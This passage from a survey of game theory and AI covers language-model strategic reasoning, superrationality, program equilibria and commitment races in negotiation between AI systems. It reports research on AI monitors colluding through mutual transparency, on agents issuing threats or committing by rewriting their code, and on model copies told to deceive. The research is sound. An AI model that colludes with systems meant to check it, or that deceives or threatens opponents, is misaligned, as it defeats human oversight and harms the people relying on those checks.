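The models also had to write their answers in a strict format, which makes the low scores harder to interpret. The larger Qwen3-32B produced a valid answer only 8% of the time.

Bin Tareaf changed the payoffs of a one-round ultimatum game so that the responder gets 40 points out of 100 for refusing. A responder who cares only about points should now refuse every offer below 40. Only one of twelve small open-weight models put its cut-off at 40, and it was the only one its developers had trained to reason. Qwen3-32B refused offers of 30 or less but accepted 33 and 37, giving up 7 and 3 points. Its cut-off matched the level at which people tend to refuse unfair offers in the ordinary game, so this looks like recall. Qwen3-8B accepted all 540 offers it was given, including offers of 10. However, Bin Tareaf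 had turned off the Qwen3 models' optional reasoning mode, so the results don't show what they can do with it.

Teo tested Qwen 2.5, an older family of models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, so the results are evidence only about small models of that generation. In the two-thirds game, each model kept repeating one or two guesses, while people's guesses spread over several levels. Larger models mostly guessed lower, but the largest guessed 44.4 at every setting. That is two thirds of two thirds of 100, so the model may have reasoned two steps down from the highest possible guess or remembered the number.

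Teo concludes that these models retrieve a fixed level of reasoning for each type of game. In a ten-round game about contributing to a shared fund, people gave less over time, while the models' contributions stayed the same or rose. Teo also cites other work in which stronger models do things his did not, such as defecting in a known final round.

Results for larger models give stronger evidence that the models reason. Zhang and Sarkar altered the 11–20 game so that the published answer was wrong, and the ring game was new. Three of the four models chose exactly the right move in at least 71% of ring games when they knew the opponent's level. They couldn't have done this by recalling a published answer, although the prompts told them how to reason about levels.

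*Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models* (Sohail, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models can find the right depth without such help. GPT-5 played a version of rock-paper-scissors, with the letters J, Q and Z as the moves, against an algorithm that reasoned at level 0, 1 or 2 for 40 rounds at a time. GPT-5 adjusted its depth to each opponent and did better than the human participants.

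Other models did less well in a second game, in which an employee decides whether to work or shirk while an employer decides whether to inspect. Most earned less than people did. GPT-4.1 caught up when prompted to predict the employer's move before choosing, which raised its average payoff from 18.5 to 27.8. The same prompt raised Gemini 2.0 Flash's payoff from 14.2 to 22.4 even though its predictions were worse than chance, so a higher payoff doesn't prove that a model understands its opponent better.

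*Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models* (2025) uses tournaments of the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma to argue that language models reason rather than just recall what they have read. It gives three grounds: the models met situations that no earlier tournament contained, they had distinct styles despite presumably having read the same literature, and their written explanations showed them adapting to opponents. The first is the strongest, because models could also develop distinct styles by recalling different parts of what they read, and a written explanation may not describe the calculation that produced the move.

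The tests suggest that recall explains much of what small models do when they don't reason at length, but not the stronger models' results. However, most of the opponents in these tests were algorithms with a fixed level of reasoning, and predicting an opponent that reasons as well as you do is a different problem.

*GENSTRAT* (2026) comes closer to that problem by having ten models play 27 games against an exact equilibrium strategy. One model chose an equilibrium move almost every time and played about as well as the equilibrium itself. But no model randomised in the proportions the equilibrium requires. This doesn't worsen a model's results against an opponent that plays the equilibrium, but in a game like matching pennies, a model with predictable habits would lose to an opponent that could predict them.

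## Predicting an opponent from similarity or partial knowledge

A level-k player assumes that its opponent reasons one step less than it does. A player could instead assume that its opponent reasons exactly as it does, and predict that the opponent will reach the same conclusion. Some people think that two players who can rely on this assumption should cooperate in the Prisoner's Dilemma, even if neither can observe the other.

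### Superrationality

Hofstadter (1985), in *Metamagical Themas*, describes a game he ran by letter with twenty friends. Each friend chose once whether to cooperate or defect, and that choice was paired with the choice of each of the other nineteen. In each pair, both players got $3 if both cooperated and $1 if both defected. If only one defected, the defector got $5 and the other got nothing. Each friend would therefore get $57 if all twenty cooperated and $19 if all twenty defected. The friends were not allowed to consult each other, and the letter told them they were all about equally bright.

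Hofstadter hoped that they would all cooperate. His argument is a fuller version of the one about two good students who get the same sum, and it has four premises:

- The players all have the same options and payoffs.
- Reason alone determines what to do, just as arithmetic determines that 507 divided by 13 is 39.
- Every player follows reason alone and reaches the right answer.
- Every player knows this about the others, knows that they know it, and so on.

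All twenty players will then give the same answer, so each will get $57 if they all cooperate or $19 if they all defect. Each should therefore cooperate. Hofstadter calls players who reason like this "superrational". He never published a full theory, but in Demski's summary, a superrational player reasons as if it controlled the other player's policy, at least in symmetric games. Such a player avoids the regress because it doesn't have to follow the chain of predictions to know that the other player will reach the same answer.

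Superrational players may also randomise. In another of Hofstadter's puzzles, twenty players can each send a telegram to claim a billion dollars, but nobody gets anything unless exactly one telegram arrives. If all the players reach the same definite answer, either twenty telegrams arrive or none do. Their best shared rule is for each to send a telegram with probability 1/20. Exactly one then arrives about 38% of the time, so each player has just under a 2% chance of winning.

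But a player who expects the other nineteen to follow this rule could raise its chance of winning to 38% by sending a telegram for certain. Hofstadter replies that anyone who would do this never really decided to follow the rule.

### Evidence without influence

The same temptation is the main objection to superrationality in the Prisoner's Dilemma. Binmore (2015), in *Why all the fuss?*, compares the argument for superrationality to a question his mother used to ask, "Suppose everybody behaved like that?" He answers that he is not everybody, and that if his behaviour won't affect anyone else's, it doesn't matter what would happen if it did. In a review of Robert Axelrod's *The Complexity of Cooperation*, Binmore calls the argument the "Symmetry Fallacy" and attributes it to the psychologist Anatol Rapoport.

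Hofstadter accepts that one player's choice has no effect on another's. He imagines that the other players' answers to 507 divided by 13 are already in sealed envelopes on the table. A player who corrects her own answer from 49 to 39 now expects to find 39 in the envelopes, though she knows her correction didn't change what is in them. In the same way, a player who concludes that reason requires cooperation should expect to find "cooperate" in the other envelopes.

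The comparison with arithmetic is not exact, though. A student can work out 507 divided by 13 without asking what would happen if everyone wrote 39, but a superrational player arrives at "cooperate" by comparing what would happen if everyone cooperated with what would happen if everyone defected. The four premises imply only that all the players choose alike, which they would also do if they all defected. Binmore could therefore accept every premise and still hold that it is rational for everyone to defect.

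The two sides disagree about how a player should compare its options. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* sets out both methods. With the payoffs used earlier (2 each for mutual cooperation, 1 each for mutual defection and, if only one defects, 3 for the defector and 0 for the other), they work as follows.

- An evidential decision theorist treats her own move as evidence about her opponent's. If the opponent makes the same move as she does with probability *s*, cooperating is worth 2*s* and defecting is worth 3(1 − *s*) + *s* = 3 − 2*s*. Cooperating is better if *s* is above 75%.
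- A causal decision theorist uses the same probability, *q*, that the opponent cooperates, whichever move he is considering. Cooperating is then worth 2*q* and defecting is worth 3*q* + (1 − *q*) = 2*q* + 1. Defecting is always better by 1, even against an exact copy.

The self-predicting agents that use reflective oracles follow the evidential method. They only need to be 50% sure of facing a copy, because an opponent that isn't a copy may happen to make the same move.

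David Lewis pointed out that this disagreement is the same as the one over Newcomb's problem. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, defecting adds 1 to a player's own payoff, and cooperating adds 2 to the opponent's. Each player can therefore treat the 1 as a small box it may take or leave, and the 2 as a closed box its opponent has either filled or left empty. Causal theorists take both boxes because the contents are already fixed. Evidential theorists leave the small box because players who leave it usually find the closed box full.

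Two identical evidential reasoners get 2 each, while two identical causal reasoners get 1 each. Causal theorists can accept this and still point out that each causal reasoner made the best possible reply to the other's move. The result doesn't settle which theory is right, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that both still have committed supporters. *Newcomb's Problem and Repeated Prisoners’ Dilemmas* (2022) proposes that the causal answer is right for a single round and the evidential answer for a game that repeats indefinitely. But in a repeated game a player's move can affect what its opponent does later, so a causal theorist may also have a reason to cooperate.

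### Equal ability and equal reasoning

Hofstadter told his twenty friends that they were equally bright, but they did not reason alike. Fourteen defected and six cooperated, so the defectors got $43 each and the cooperators got $15. Some cooperated for reasons unrelated to his argument. One tossed a coin, and another didn't want a magazine to report that he had defected.

One of the defectors, Scott Buresh, did use himself as a model of the others. He found that he wanted to cooperate about a third of the time, so he guessed that six or seven people would cooperate, which was almost exactly right. He then worked out that he would earn more by defecting, but he didn't treat that choice as evidence about what anyone else would choose.

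Two programs can be exactly equal in ability and still choose differently. The mirror-image argument that Duclaux and colleagues used for DupocBot and CupodBot applies to every program in their proof system. Swapping "cooperate" and "defect" throughout a program's code produces a second program with the same axioms and proof budget, which always makes the opposite move when the two play each other.

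The symmetry argument works only if both players use the same method to decide, and players with equal deductive power may still use different methods. Players with unequal deductive power can also make the same choice. For example, two bounded FairBots with different budgets both cooperate if both budgets are large enough.

Even a small doubt about whether others reason the same way can stop people from cooperating. Hofstadter's friend Bob Wolf invented a game in which each of twenty people may press a button to receive $100. If nobody presses, everyone gets $1,000, but if anyone does, those who held back get nothing. Holding back is better only if there is more than a 10% chance that all nineteen others will hold back too. If they decide independently, each of them has to be at least 89% likely to hold back.

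Everyone holding back is a Nash equilibrium here, unlike in the Prisoner's Dilemma, so causal and evidential theorists can both recommend it. Wolf said he would press the button even if the others were all logicians. Hofstadter thinks that clever players may do worse here than slow ones. Each clever player notices their own slight doubt, infers that the others have it too, and so becomes more doubtful. He calls this "reverberant doubt".

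### Policies that can see how similar they are

Players would be less uncertain about each other if they could measure how similar they were. *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2022) studies games in which each player submits a policy, and each policy receives one number that indicates how different the two policies are. The paper avoids the argument over Newcomb's problem by asking which policy a person should submit. If the opponent's policy responds to similarity, the choice of policy causally affects the opponent's move, so even a causal decision theorist can have a reason to submit a policy that cooperates.

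In their simplest example, a policy is defined by a threshold. It cooperates if the difference it is given is no greater than the threshold, and otherwise defects. The difference between two policies is the gap between their thresholds, but each policy is given this gap plus its own random error, drawn uniformly from between 0 and 1. Both players get 3 if they cooperate and 1 if they defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 4 and the other gets 0.

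Suppose that Player 2 submits a threshold of 1. Player 1 then has these options, among others.

| Player 1's threshold | Player 1 cooperates | Player 2 cooperates | Player 1's average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 100% | 80% | 2.40 |
| 1 | 100% | 100% | 3.00 |
| 0.9 | 80% | 90% | 2.90 |
| 0.75 | 50% | 75% | 2.75 |
| 0.5 | 0% | 50% | 2.50 |
| 0 | 0% | 0% | 1.00 |

Player 1 can defect more often only by lowering its threshold, but this makes its policy less like Player 2's, so Player 2 defects more often too. If Player 1 lowers its threshold by 0.1, it defects 20% of the time and gains 0.2, but Player 2 then defects 10% of the time and Player 1 loses 0.3. Two thresholds of 1 are therefore in equilibrium, and both players always cooperate.

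The players can also be too tolerant. If both thresholds were 1.5, Player 1 could defect half the time by lowering its own to 1, and Player 2 would still always cooperate. With this kind of error, there are only two kinds of equilibrium: either the thresholds are equal and between 0 and 1, or neither is above 0 and both players always defect.

The result depends on the payoffs and on the kind of error. With the usual payoffs of 2, 1, 3 and 0, a player who lowers their threshold slightly from 1 neither gains nor loses, so two thresholds of 1 are only just in equilibrium. If the errors also follow a bell curve, the thresholds must be equal and no higher than the curve's peak. Half the errors are above the peak, so the players can cooperate at most half the time.

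Oesterheld and colleagues also prove a folk theorem like the one for programs that read each other's code. For any outcome that gives each player at least its minimax payoff, there is some measure of difference under which policies can produce that outcome in equilibrium. Their proof uses a measure that equals 0 if both players submit the expected policies and 1 if either submits anything else. Each policy plays its strategy for the chosen outcome when it receives a 0 and punishes the other player when it receives a 1.

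A single bit of information is therefore enough, but this measure works more like CliqueBot's check than an ordinary judgement of similarity. It can even support an equilibrium in which one player always cooperates and the other cooperates only two thirds of the time.

A second theorem rules out such lopsided results under more natural conditions. It covers symmetric games in which each player's move adds a fixed amount to each payoff, whatever the other player does, such as a Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs of this kind. The similarity measure must treat both players alike and rate no policy as more similar to a given policy than an exact copy. A player must also be able to make any move while appearing as different as possible. Under these conditions, both players get the same payoff in any equilibrium that no other equilibrium improves on. The main step in the proof is that a player getting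 less than the other could do better by submitting a copy of the other's policy.

This makes choosing among equilibria much easier than it is when players can read each other's full code, but players still have to avoid the equilibrium in which both always defect.

### Learning to cooperate with similar policies

To test whether neural networks could learn such policies, Oesterheld and colleagues designed a more complicated Prisoner's Dilemma. Each move in this game is a mathematical function, and the payoffs depend on how close it is to two other functions, one representing cooperation and the other defection. Each player gets −1 if both fully cooperate and −5 if both fully defect. The two networks took turns, each adjusting its policy to improve its own payoff against the other's current policy.

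Networks that started from random settings generally learned to defect, and the average payoff over 26 runs was −5.26. Learning to defect is expected, because defecting is the best response to any opponent that ignores similarity. A network gains by cooperating with similar policies only if its opponent has already learned to do the same.

Oesterheld and colleagues therefore first trained each network to do well against both an exact copy of itself and randomly generated opponents. After this training, 26 of 28 runs ended in partial cooperation. The average payoff across all 28 was −2.77, a little more than halfway from full defection to full cooperation, and the two players' payoffs differed by only 0.04 on average.

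The networks cooperated almost fully at the end of the advance training, but quickly lost some of this cooperation once they began to adapt to each other. Oesterheld and colleagues warn that a network that has learned to tell copies from random policies may fail to recognise a well-trained opponent that will defect.

### Programs that have only a belief about their opponent

The partial-transparency model of Duclaux and colleagues covers other kinds of incomplete information. In this model, a program receives a probability distribution over possible opponents instead of the opponent's code. This distribution, or belief, depends on the program the opponent actually submitted, but several programs may produce the same belief.

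Duclaux and colleagues adapt DupocBot and other programs to this setting by giving each a level of caution between 0 and 1. The program checks separately whether it would cooperate with each possible opponent, adds up the probabilities of those it would cooperate with, and cooperates if the total is at least its level of caution. Suppose the adapted DupocBot assigns a 70% probability to programs that would pass DupocBot's test and 30% to DefectBot. It cooperates if its caution is 0.6 and defects if it is 0.8. With a caution of 0.6, it can lose to a defector, which the original DupocBot never does.

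Information about an opponent is useless for this purpose if the opponent can change its move without changing the information. Duclaux and colleagues say that a player who can always do this has "undetectable deviations". More exactly, for any program the player might submit, any belief that program might receive and any move, the player could instead submit a program that looks the same to its opponent and makes that move when it receives that belief.

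They prove that if both players have undetectable deviations, the outcomes of program equilibria are exactly the Nash equilibria of the ordinary game. The theorem covers equilibria in which neither player randomises.

1. Take any program equilibrium, and suppose that Player 1's move is not a best response to Player 2's move.
2. Player 1 can substitute a program that looks the same to Player 2 but makes the best response. The new program receives the same belief as the old one, because that belief depends only on Player 2's program.
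3. Player 2's program also receives the same belief as before, so it makes the same move as before.
4. Player 1 now gets a higher payoff, which is impossible if the programs were in equilibrium. Player 1's move must therefore have been a best response after all, and so must Player 2's, by the same argument. The two moves form a Nash equilibrium.
5. Conversely, programs that always make the moves of a Nash equilibrium are in program equilibrium here too, just as they are when programs can read each other's code.

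This leaves mutual defection as the only equilibrium in the Prisoner's Dilemma, and no equilibrium in matching pennies unless the players choose their programs at random.

The condition holds when a player knows nothing about its opponent, but it can also hold when the player knows a good deal. Suppose a player can test its opponent's program only on a fixed set of questions. If the program can distinguish these questions from the real game, it can answer all of them cooperatively and then defect in the game.

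However, the condition requires many programs to look alike. Every group of programs that look the same must contain at least one program for each possible move, so with eight programs and two moves, the opponent can have at most four different beliefs.

### How much transparency cooperation needs

Duclaux and colleagues then varied how much the eight programs in their population simulations could learn about each other. Two programs that both cooperated scored 2 each, and two that both defected scored 0. A lone defector scored 3 while its opponent lost 1. They were interested in AI systems that are supposed to check one another, where cooperation could mean collusion.

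They measured transparency as the share of uncertainty about the opponent's identity that the information removes on average. Eight equally likely programs amount to 3 bits of uncertainty, so a transparency of 0.5 removes 1.5 bits on average. They tried two kinds of information. One gave more probability to programs that behaved like the real opponent, and the other gave more to programs whose code was similar to the opponent's.

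For each combination of transparency and caution, they worked out all the equilibria and repeated the population simulations. The table gives the lowest transparency, to the nearest 0.01, at which an equilibrium with full cooperation existed.

| Caution | Information about behaviour | Information about code |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.14 | 0.07 |
| 0.6 | 0.29 | 0.20 |
| 0.7 | 0.44 | 0.37 |
| 0.8 | 0.48 | 0.57 |
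| 0.9 | 0.66 | 0.79 |
| 1.0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The change at these thresholds was abrupt. With a caution of 0.8 and information about behaviour, mutual defection was the only equilibrium outcome at a transparency of 0.47. At 0.48 and above, full cooperation was also an equilibrium outcome, and every simulated population reached full cooperation.

Below the thresholds, populations ended in mutual defection, except in three narrow ranges where they kept cycling between programs and about 20% of encounters were mutually cooperative. More cautious programs need more transparency because they have to assign a higher probability to opponents they would cooperate with. With a caution of 1, DupocBot defects if there is any chance that it is facing DefectBot.

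Cooperation can fail even when every deviation is detectable. At every transparency above zero, each of the eight programs produced a different belief, so switching programs always changed the opponent's information. But at low transparency, the change was too small to make a cautious program act differently.

The exact thresholds apply only to these eight programs, all with the same level of caution. They also depend on an assumption about two pairings, DupocBot against each of two programs that simulate their opponents. In both, DupocBot's move depends on whether it can prove within its budget that another search fails. Whether it can is an open question, and the table assumes that it can't. If it can, high transparency still leads to full cooperation, but there isn't always a single threshold, because at the higher levels of caution cooperative equilibria appear at some low levels of transparency,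 disappear as transparency rises, and then return.

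## Negotiation between AI systems of equal ability

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two programs that read each other's code can both do well by cooperating. Negotiators have a harder problem, because many deals are better for both sides than no deal, and each side prefers a different one.

### Dividing 100 units

Suppose two programs have to divide 100 units. Each can read the other's code, and each then demands a share. If the demands total 100 or less, each program gets what it demanded. Otherwise, both get nothing.

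Without the code, every pair of demands that adds up to exactly 100 is a Nash equilibrium, including 60–40 and 50–50. If one player is going to demand 60, for example, the other does best by demanding 40, and the best reply to a demand of 40 is 60.

Reading code doesn't narrow this down. Suppose Player 1's program demands 60 if it can prove, within its proof budget, that its opponent will demand at most 40, and otherwise demands all 100. Player 2's program demands 40 if it can prove, within its own budget, that its opponent will demand at most 60, and otherwise demands 100. A short proof that the demands will be 60 and 40 would lead both programs to make those demands. The prediction is self-fulfilling, as it is when two bounded FairBots cooperate, so the programs split the units 60–40 if their budgets are large enough. Neither player could gain by submitting a different program, because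 Player 1's program never leaves Player 2 more than 40, and Player 2's never leaves Player 1 more than 60.

The same construction works for 50–50 and 40–60. The trouble starts when the two players write their programs for different splits.

| Split that Player 1's program is for | Split that Player 2's program is for | Player 1 gets | Player 2 gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60–40 | 60–40 | 60 | 40 |
| 50–50 | 50–50 | 50 | 50 |
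| 40–60 | 40–60 | 40 | 60 |
| 60–40 | 50–50 | 0 | 0 |
| 60–40 | 40–60 | 0 | 0 |
| 40–60 | 60–40 | 40 | 40 |

In the last row both players made modest demands, and 20 units are wasted. In the two rows where both get nothing, neither program mispredicted the other, since it is easy to prove that a program that only ever demands 60 or 100 will not settle for 40. Proofs establish what a program will do, but the split depends on which programs the players chose to submit, and a bigger proof budget does not change that choice.

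The folk theorem for program equilibrium implies the same difficulty in many other games. Conitzer and Oesterheld warn that each player may pick an equilibrium that is slightly better for itself, and that the resulting combination of strategies may be neither an equilibrium nor a good outcome. They think AI researchers have neglected the problem partly because many popular test games are two-player zero-sum games, where it doesn't matter which equilibrium strategy a player chooses.

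### Committing before thinking

A player could try to avoid a clash by submitting a more flexible program, such as one that demands 50 if it can prove that its opponent will demand at most 50, and otherwise demands 40. Two of these programs split the units equally, by the usual self-fulfilling argument. Against a stubborn program that always demands 60 without examining its opponent, the flexible program finds no proof, so it demands 40 and gets it.

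| | Player 2: stubborn | Player 2: flexible |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1: stubborn** | 0, 0 | 60, 40 |
| **Player 1: flexible** | 40, 60 | 50, 50 |

These payoffs have the structure of Chicken, the game in which two drivers head straight for each other and the one who swerves loses. The stubborn program does better than the flexible one when they meet, although it does no reasoning. As in Nesov's version of Newcomb's problem, the side that predicts better does worse.

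Kokotajlo (2019), in *The Commitment Races problem*, argues that AI systems could come under pressure to commit themselves dangerously early. He considers agents that judge actions only by their expected consequences, regardless of how the situation came about. He calls them bullies because they threaten others they expect to give in, and cowards because they give in to credible threats whenever resisting would be worse for them, unless they are worried enough about their reputation.

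Among agents like this, whoever commits first can largely dictate what the others do. Here, "first" means having learned less about the other agent when committing, not necessarily committing earlier in time. An agent that studies its opponent for longer may discover that the opponent has already committed to demanding 60, and it will then settle for 40. Each agent therefore has a reason to commit before it has thought about the other, and if both do, they get nothing.

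In the table above, being stubborn is the better choice if the opponent has a less than 20% chance of being stubborn. There is an equilibrium in which each player is stubborn exactly 20% of the time, so they clash in 4% of negotiations and average 48 units each instead of 50. If each side lost 100 units in a clash instead of getting nothing, each would be stubborn less than 7% of the time, and they would clash about once in 225 negotiations. These figures suggest that the race is fairly harmless if each player has correctly estimated how often the other commits. An agent that commits in order to avoid thinking about its opponent has not made that estimate.

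Agents can also come into conflict while trying to be fair. Kokotajlo imagines two AI systems that each resolve to punish anyone who demands more than a fair share, but define fairness differently. One uses the Nash bargaining solution, which maximises the product of the two sides' gains. The other uses the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, which gives each side the same fraction of the most it could have got. Suppose they are dividing 100 hours of computing time, and Player 2 has no use for more than 50.

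- Under the Nash solution, each gets 50 hours, since no other split gives a higher product.
- Under the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, Player 1 gets two thirds of its maximum of 100, and Player 2 gets two thirds of its maximum of 50, which makes 66.7 and 33.3 hours.

If Player 1 has committed to the Kalai–Smorodinsky share and Player 2 to the Nash share, their demands total 116.7 hours, and each believes it is resisting an unfair demand.

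One objection is that an intelligent system would foresee this and make a wiser commitment. Kokotajlo replies that thinking of a wiser commitment takes time, and the incentive to commit early leaves less of it. Another objection is that people seldom make threats or fight damaging battles, so AI systems might not either. He answers that software can bind itself much more firmly than a person can, just by altering its own code, and that reputation may restrain it less. People also do make threats and fight damaging battles, especially where nobody enforces order. A third objection is that any system foolish enough to accept the argument "commit now, before the others do" would accept many similar arguments and be too foolish to do much harm. Kokotajlo hopes this is right but wouldn't count on it. He isn't certain that commitment races are a big problem.

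The argument depends on conditions that an AI system might not meet. The other side has to learn of the commitment, believe it, and still be free and willing to adapt. If the opponent would rather get nothing than accept 40, demanding 60 gains nothing. But that refusal works as a deterrent only if the side demanding 60 learns of it before committing, so the opponent also has to try to commit first.

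### Conditional commitments and safe Pareto improvements

A commitment is less dangerous if it takes effect only when the other side does its part. Conitzer and Oesterheld give the example of two charitable funds with $10,000 each. Both value fighting global warming at 2 units per dollar. Each values cleaning the streets of its own town at 3 units per dollar, and presumably puts no value on the other town's streets. Acting separately, both funds clean streets and get 30,000 units each. If both gave to fighting global warming, each would get 40,000, because each also values the other's donation. A promise to give to this cause if the other fund does too lets them reach this outcome without either risking exploitation.

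Conditional commitments work well for the funds because there is one obvious deal to aim for. When the parties are dividing 100 units, one might commit to "I'll take 50 if you will" and the other to "I'll take 60 if you take 40", which are incompatible. The conditions protect each player from being exploited, but they don't determine how the units are split.

A compulsory waiting period could resolve some collisions between commitments. Each party announces a commitment that doesn't bind until the period ends, then confirms or withdraws it after seeing what the others have announced. But someone has to enforce the delay, and the parties may start racing to decide how they will respond when it ends.

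Conitzer and Oesterheld also discuss "disarmament", in which players take turns giving up some of their options. Each step must be verifiable, so that neither side gives up most of its options before the other has given up any. Determining whether disarmament can reach a given outcome is computationally hard in general. But if players can also rule out mixed strategies, cooperation is always attainable. Conitzer and Oesterheld suggest that this approach suits AI systems, which could take turns committing to lines of code that rule out certain random choices.

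*Safe Pareto improvements for delegated game playing* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2022) proposes a different kind of remedy. A Pareto improvement is a change that makes somebody better off and nobody worse off. In the paper, players send delegates to negotiate for them and tell the delegates to play a game with altered payoffs. Tobias Baumann's earlier idea of a "surrogate goal" shows how this could help. An agent's owner gives it a second goal, such as protecting a worthless object, and makes it care about that goal as much as its real one. An opponent can then get the same concessions by threatening the object, and if the negotiation fails and the opponent carries out its threat, it destroys nothing of value. This works only if the opponent knows about the surrogate goal and is as willing to threaten it as the real one.

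*Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (2024) defines the idea more generally for programs that read each other's code. A safe Pareto improvement is a rule that turns any pair of programs into a new pair, so that neither player ever gets less than before and, for at least one pair, at least one player gets more. The paper builds such rules out of "renegotiation", in which the programs work out what they would have done by default and then move to an outcome better for both, if there is one.

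In the example with 100 units, both players could add a clause to their programs that gives each of them 20 units instead of nothing if their demands are incompatible. For any two programs they might have submitted, adding the clause leaves neither player worse off. Its main attraction is that the players don't have to agree on which split is fair.

But the guarantee compares outcomes for the same programs with and without the clause, and players who know about the clause might write different programs, because it makes being stubborn less risky. In the equilibrium where both players mix, each is stubborn a third of the time instead of a fifth, and the average payoff falls from 48 to 46.7. If the clause gave each player 40 after a clash, a stubborn program would never do worse than a flexible one. The remedy therefore assumes that players choose the same demands as they would without it.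 This is hard to check, since a program's code doesn't show what its author would have written without the clause.

Researchers are still working out where safe Pareto improvements exist. *Choosing What Game to Play without Selecting Equilibria* (2025) infers them from pairwise constraints, without predicting which equilibrium the players will reach. *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* (2026) examines how widely the approach applies.

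### Can language models use each other's code?

Results about open-source games would matter more if real AI systems could read a strategy and respond to it sensibly. Swadesh Sistla and Max Kleiman-Weiner tested this in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*. They took 239 programs for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma from a public library and asked twelve language models whether each program would cooperate in all ten rounds against an opponent that always cooperates.

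OpenAI's o4-mini did best, with 88% correct. It still got 84% when every name in the code, including revealing ones like "TitForTat", was replaced with a meaningless string. Mistral Small, a much weaker model, went from 40% to 80% when the prompt told it to reason step by step. All the models date from 2025 or earlier, so current ones would probably do better. However, the task is much easier than predicting a peer, because the opponent's behaviour is fixed and known, so no regress arises.

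In a second experiment, copies of the model Kimi K2 played matches of ten stages. In each stage, two copies each wrote a Python program, and the programs, which could read each other's code, played ten rounds of a game. Before writing its next program, each copy saw its opponent's last one. The researchers told some copies only to maximise their payoff, some to do so without deceiving or exploiting anyone, and some to use deception where it helped.

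The programs examined their opponents' code most in the first stage, and much less after that. But the models kept adapting. A separate model judged that more than 90% of the programs written after the first stage showed some reaction to the opponent's previous program. The models had shifted prediction from the program, which has to respond to an opponent that is reading it at the same moment, to the pause between stages, when the opponent's last program is fixed. This avoids the regress, but the opponent may have changed its program by the next stage.

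In the Prisoner's Dilemma the programs became simpler as the models settled on variants of tit-for-tat. The deceptive copies didn't do much better than their opponents. When Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner simulated a population in which successful types spread, either the cooperative or the deceptive type could take over, depending on the starting mix. In a second game, where players collect coins on a grid and can take each other's, the plain payoff-maximisers always took over.

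Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving*, had o4-mini write a best response to an opponent's fixed program, then swapped the roles and repeated. After each attempt, the model received any error messages and a record of the game. In three small games where both players get the same payoff, the programs quickly reached the best possible outcome. A mismatch in one of these games carries a penalty of −30, which often drives simpler learning methods towards a safer but worse choice. In a harder game about gathering food on a grid, performance fluctuated and got worse towards the end. All four games are cooperative, so the players had nothing to bargain over.

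In *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (Glass, 2026), players write their strategies in ordinary prose instead of code. In each round, a "dictator" either splits 60 units equally with a recipient or takes everything. A language model, Claude Opus 4.6, reads both players' strategies and determines which choice the dictator's strategy implies. Payoffs rise with the logarithm of the amount received, so a recipient gains about five times as much from a share as the dictator loses by giving it. Glass matched nine strategies in all 81 combinations.

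| Strategy | Rule for sharing | Total score |
|---|---|---|
| Mirror | share if the recipient would share with me | 59.1 |
| Cooperation coalition | share with cooperators, unless they are too generous | 59.0 |
| Chivalry | treat recipients as they would treat someone who always shares | 57.7 |
| Conditional cooperator | share with those who reciprocate | 56.3 |
| Generous | always share | 48.1 |
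| Selfish | never share | 40.4 |

When two Mirrors meet, the rule allows them either to share with each other or to take from each other. FairBot's rule doesn't leave this choice open, because FairBot defects unless it has a proof of cooperation. For the Mirrors, the judging model decided between these outcomes. In its written reasoning, it compared Mirror to tit-for-tat and concluded that two such strategies would share. Glass acknowledges that the cooperative result comes from the judge and not from the strategies.

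The judge therefore serves the same purpose as a shared reflective oracle does for idealised agents. Both sides rely on it, and it determines which equilibrium they play. Two negotiators with different models would have no common judge, but they might not need one. When GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 judged the same 81 pairings, they agreed with the original decisions in 79 and 78 cases respectively. Models from different companies may interpret a strategy similarly because they learned from similar text.

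One pairing resembles Kokotajlo's two enforcers of fairness. Cooperation coalition punishes players who are generous to exploiters, while Chivalry punishes players who take from the generous. Both share with Mirror and take from Selfish, but they also take from each other, and each scores 4.1 instead of the 6.9 it would have scored by sharing. Each could read the other's strategy in full, but that couldn't resolve their disagreement about what deserves punishment.

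### Strong play without randomness

The language models in these experiments mostly had a shared interest in cooperating, whereas *GENSTRAT* studies pure conflict. It generates new two-player betting games with hidden cards, so that models cannot have memorised the answers, and solves 27 of them.

Ten models played against the exact equilibrium. The five strongest roughly broke even, losing an average of 0.004 chips per deal, while the three weakest lost an average of 0.88. Of GPT-6 Astra's decisions in the main tournament, 99.1% were as good as any alternative against an equilibrium opponent.

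None of the models randomised as the equilibrium does, though a model can break even without doing so. Each model was tested on situations in which the equilibrium randomises, and received the same prompt ten times in each. Astra changed its answer in only 9% of these situations. GPT-5.4 came closest to the equilibrium proportions.

An opponent that knew these habits could exploit them only slightly, gaining about 0.02 chips per deal against Astra, 0.06 against the top models on average and 0.13 against the weakest. Hidden cards, which matching pennies lacks, probably limit these gains because they can make a player unpredictable without a coin toss.

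Learning a peer's habits might be easy. In a separate check, the same models repeated their own answer to an identical prompt 88–97% of the time. An opponent with access to the same model and a good guess at its prompt could run its own copy to predict the answer. A model can avoid being predicted this way by using a private source of randomness, such as a program that tosses a coin.

The models were also good at exploiting a strategy once they knew it. Other models wrote programs to play 20 of the games, and showing a model its opponent's program improved its margin by 0.72 chips a game. On a scale from 0 (the worst possible reply) to 1 (the best), GPT-5.4 rose from 0.81 to about 1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 from 0.71 to about 1. The programs couldn't read the model in return, so the experiment only covers cases where one side can see the other's strategy.

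GENSTRAT includes one negotiation, over a contract with four issues and private valuations. Models that ranked higher in the betting games also tended to claim more of each deal, with a rank correlation of 0.82. The correlation with the deals' total value to both sides was lower, at 0.54. With one exception, only the five weaker models accepted deals that were worse for them than walking away.

### A market run by agents

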